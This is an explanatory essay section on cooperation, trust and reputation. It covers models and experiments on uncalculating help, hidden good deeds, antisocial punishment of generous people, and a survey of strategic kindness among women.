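People choosing partners have a practical reason to care about motives, because someone who helps only when it benefits them may stop helping when it matters most. *Cooperate without looking* (Hoffman, Yoeli and Nowak, 2015) models a partnership in which one person can find out how much she would gain from betrayal before deciding whether to cooperate. Her partner sees whether she looked and can leave.

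Suppose cooperation is worth 3 a round to each partner, and the partnership would last ten rounds on average, making it worth 30. Betrayal ends the partnership, and the victim loses 50. The betrayer gains 5 nine times out of ten and 100 otherwise.

If she looks, she will cooperate when the gain is 5 and betray her partner when it is 100. Each round is then worth 0.9 × 3 − 0.1 × 50 = −2.3 to her partner, who should leave. If she never looks, the average gain from betrayal is 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 100 = 14.5. This is less than 30, so she has no reason to betray him, and he can safely stay. She does better by not looking, even if she is entirely selfish.

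In *Uncalculating cooperation is used to signal trustworthiness*, Jordan, Hoffman and colleagues (2016) tested this idea in two experiments. In one, people could check the exact cost of helping before deciding whether to help. In the other, the researchers measured how long people considered the cost. In both, people were more likely to help without calculating when others could observe how they decided. Observers trusted uncalculating helpers more, and those helpers were in fact more trustworthy.

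In *Acting without considering personal costs signals trustworthiness in helpers but not punishers*, Engeler and Raihani (2024) repeated the first design with 1,306 pairs of people in Britain. One member of each pair had 10 pence and could help the victim of an unfair exchange. As far as the helper knew, helping could cost anything from nothing to all 10 pence, but they could check the cost first, and it was always 5 pence. The other member then played a trust game with the helper, using 10 pence of their own.

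Among potential helpers, 78% looked at the price of helping when the observer would not find out whether they had checked, compared with 69% when the observer would. The table shows how those who then helped fared.

| | Helped without checking | Checked, then helped |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the observer's money sent to them | 63% | 61% |
| Share of the tripled money they returned | 49% | 44% |

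Helpers who hadn't checked were more trustworthy, but observers hardly rewarded them for it. The extra trust was worth less than half a penny to these helpers. The difference in what observers sent was not statistically significant in the full sample, though it was larger and significant among observers who had understood the instructions well. Observers also had little to lose by ignoring whether a helper had checked, since an observer who sent all 10 pence could expect to get back about 15 from a helper who hadn't checked and 13 from one who had.

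The result also shows how people can imitate sincerity. If the audience accounts for the whole difference between the two conditions, about three in ten of those who didn't look when observed would have looked in private, but held back in public to avoid seeming calculating.

In *Examining the replicability of online experiments selected by a decision market*, Holzmeister, Johannesson and colleagues (2024) tried and failed to replicate one result from Jordan and colleagues' paper, using 1,826 observations instead of 735. Engeler and Raihani's experiment is good evidence that people look less when observed, but it is less certain that observers reward them for it.

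The theoretical paper *Cooperating to show that you care* offers another reason why sincere help might be convincing. It treats a sacrifice made to help someone as a signal of how much the helper values that person. Suppose someone gives up 5 units to provide a gift worth 10 to the recipient. If the giver values each unit the recipient gains at 0.4 of a unit of their own, the gift feels like a loss of only 1. It feels like a loss of 5 to a giver who is indifferent to the recipient. If the recipient's trust is worth 3 to either giver, only the one who cares will give.

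This supplies the difference in cost that the comparison with the peacock's tail lacked. But it works only if the gift helps somebody the giver cares about and trust is worth less than the gift costs. If trust were worth 6, for example, both would give.

### Hidden good deeds

If calculated generosity is less convincing, a person might gain by hiding a good deed and letting others discover it. Observers in the *Virtue Discounting* experiments rated people who acted well in private as more virtuous. Moshe Hoffman, Christian Hilbe and Martin Nowak (2018) called hiding a good deed "burying" a signal, and worked out when it can benefit the sender. A buried signal is less likely to reach anyone, but whoever finds it can see that the sender tried to hide it.

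For example, suppose a public gift wins an ordinary ally worth 4, while a hidden gift, if discovered, wins a more demanding ally worth 20. A well-connected giver with a 50% chance of discovery can expect 10 from hiding the gift. A newcomer with a 10% chance can expect only 2, and so does better to give openly. The demanding ally can therefore treat a hidden gift as evidence that the giver is well connected.

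Anonymous giving is weaker evidence of an unselfish motive than it seems. The evidence is stronger when the giver has no realistic chance of being discovered. Even then, the person may have followed a habit that usually benefits them, though that would not make the motive less sincere.

### Hostility to generous people

A reputation for generosity can also provoke hostility. Some people attack their rivals' generosity, whereas Hardy predicted that they would expose their rivals' selfishness. Craig Parks and Asako Stone (2010) found that participants in a public goods experiment often wanted to expel a member who gave a lot and took little. Some thought this person set an undesirable standard, and others thought the person was breaking the rules.

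In public goods games where players can pay to punish one another, about 20% of the punishment falls on the most cooperative members, according to The Conversation's *Why we sometimes hate the good guy*. Researchers call this antisocial punishment, and it varies considerably between societies. National Geographic's *Punishing slackers and do-gooders* describes a comparison of 16 places by Benedikt Herrmann and colleagues, who found more antisocial punishment where people were more tolerant of tax evasion and fare-dodging. Players in Boston, the most generous, took home over two and a half times as much as those in Muscat, the least generous.

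Barclay had predicted attacks like these among people who compete to be chosen. In the four-player game with a multiplier of 1.6, suppose you give 10 tokens and a rival gives 15. Giving 16 instead would cost you 3.6 tokens and bring each other player 2.4. Or you could pay 1 token for a fine that frightens the rival into giving 9. This would cost you 3.4 tokens in all, because you would also lose your 2.4-token share of what the rival no longer gives. Either way, you end up giving more than the rival, at nearly the same cost. But the fine leaves each of the other two players 2.4 tokens worse off.

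Pleasant and Barclay, in *Why hate the good guy?* (2018), tested whether competition leads people to punish high contributors. Participants played a public goods game with punishment. Those competing to be chosen as partners for a later trust game punished high contributors more than those with no later game did. Pleasant and Barclay found that differences in contributions, confusion and the punishment of low contributors did not explain the result. The University of Guelph's *People Love to Hate on Do-Gooders, Especially at Work* (2018) reports that people punished high contributors even when this reduced the benefits for the whole group.

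The experiment supports the idea that people care how generous they are compared with others, which the weak form of competitive altruism doesn't require. The result fits a fear of looking bad at least as well as a wish to be the most generous, since Pleasant and Barclay attribute the punishment to low contributors protecting their image. The comparison also changed two things at once, because competing participants expected both a later game and a choice of partners. A fairer test would give everyone the later game but let only some of them choose partners.

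Hostility of this kind could limit how far givers try to outdo one another. If standing out attracts fines or resentment, an ambitious giver may do best by giving a little more than most people. Giving out of kindness offers little protection, because a large gift makes others look stingy by comparison whatever the motive.

### Women who report strategic kindness

Fisher and colleagues asked about motives directly in a questionnaire published in September 2026. The 103 women who took part rated 15 statements about using kindness or generosity for advantage, once for their behaviour towards women and once for their behaviour towards men. Their average rating was 2.5 on a scale from 1 to 5, so they tended to disagree that they did this. They attributed it to other women much more readily, averaging about 4 on a separate set of questions.

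The correlation between strategic kindness and Machiavellianism was .54 (95% confidence interval .39 to .67), so differences in one score accounted for about 29% of the variation in the other. Its correlation with agreeableness was −.36. High scorers considered themselves more manipulative and deceptive than other women their age, but not kinder or more generous.

The correlation is weaker evidence about competitive altruism than it appears. Many of the questionnaire's statements about kindness describe ways of manipulating people, so some overlap with Machiavellianism was almost inevitable. A woman who gives generously because she cares about others, and gains a good reputation as a result, would score low on this questionnaire, even though her generosity serves the function Hardy and Van Vugt describe.

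Differences in candour may also have inflated the correlation between strategic kindness and Machiavellianism. Fisher and colleagues expected women who were keen to present themselves well to report more strategic kindness, but they reported less (r = −.46), possibly because those who most want to seem sincere deny using kindness strategically. Women who readily admit to unflattering behaviour would score high on both measures, even if they behaved no differently from the rest.

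The sample was also small and included no men. Fisher and colleagues recruited the women online, mostly in Britain, the United States and Canada. They did not observe how generous the women were or whether anyone rewarded them for it.

Novakova and colleagues measured generosity by having 158 men and women in Prague divide money with a stranger who had no say in the split. The more agreeable participants gave more. People who say they use kindness to compete may therefore not give the most when they have nothing to gain. Fisher and colleagues propose following up their survey with public goods games in which later partners can see some contributions but not others. If the questionnaire measures a motive, high scorers should increase their giving more than low scorers when those partners can see it.
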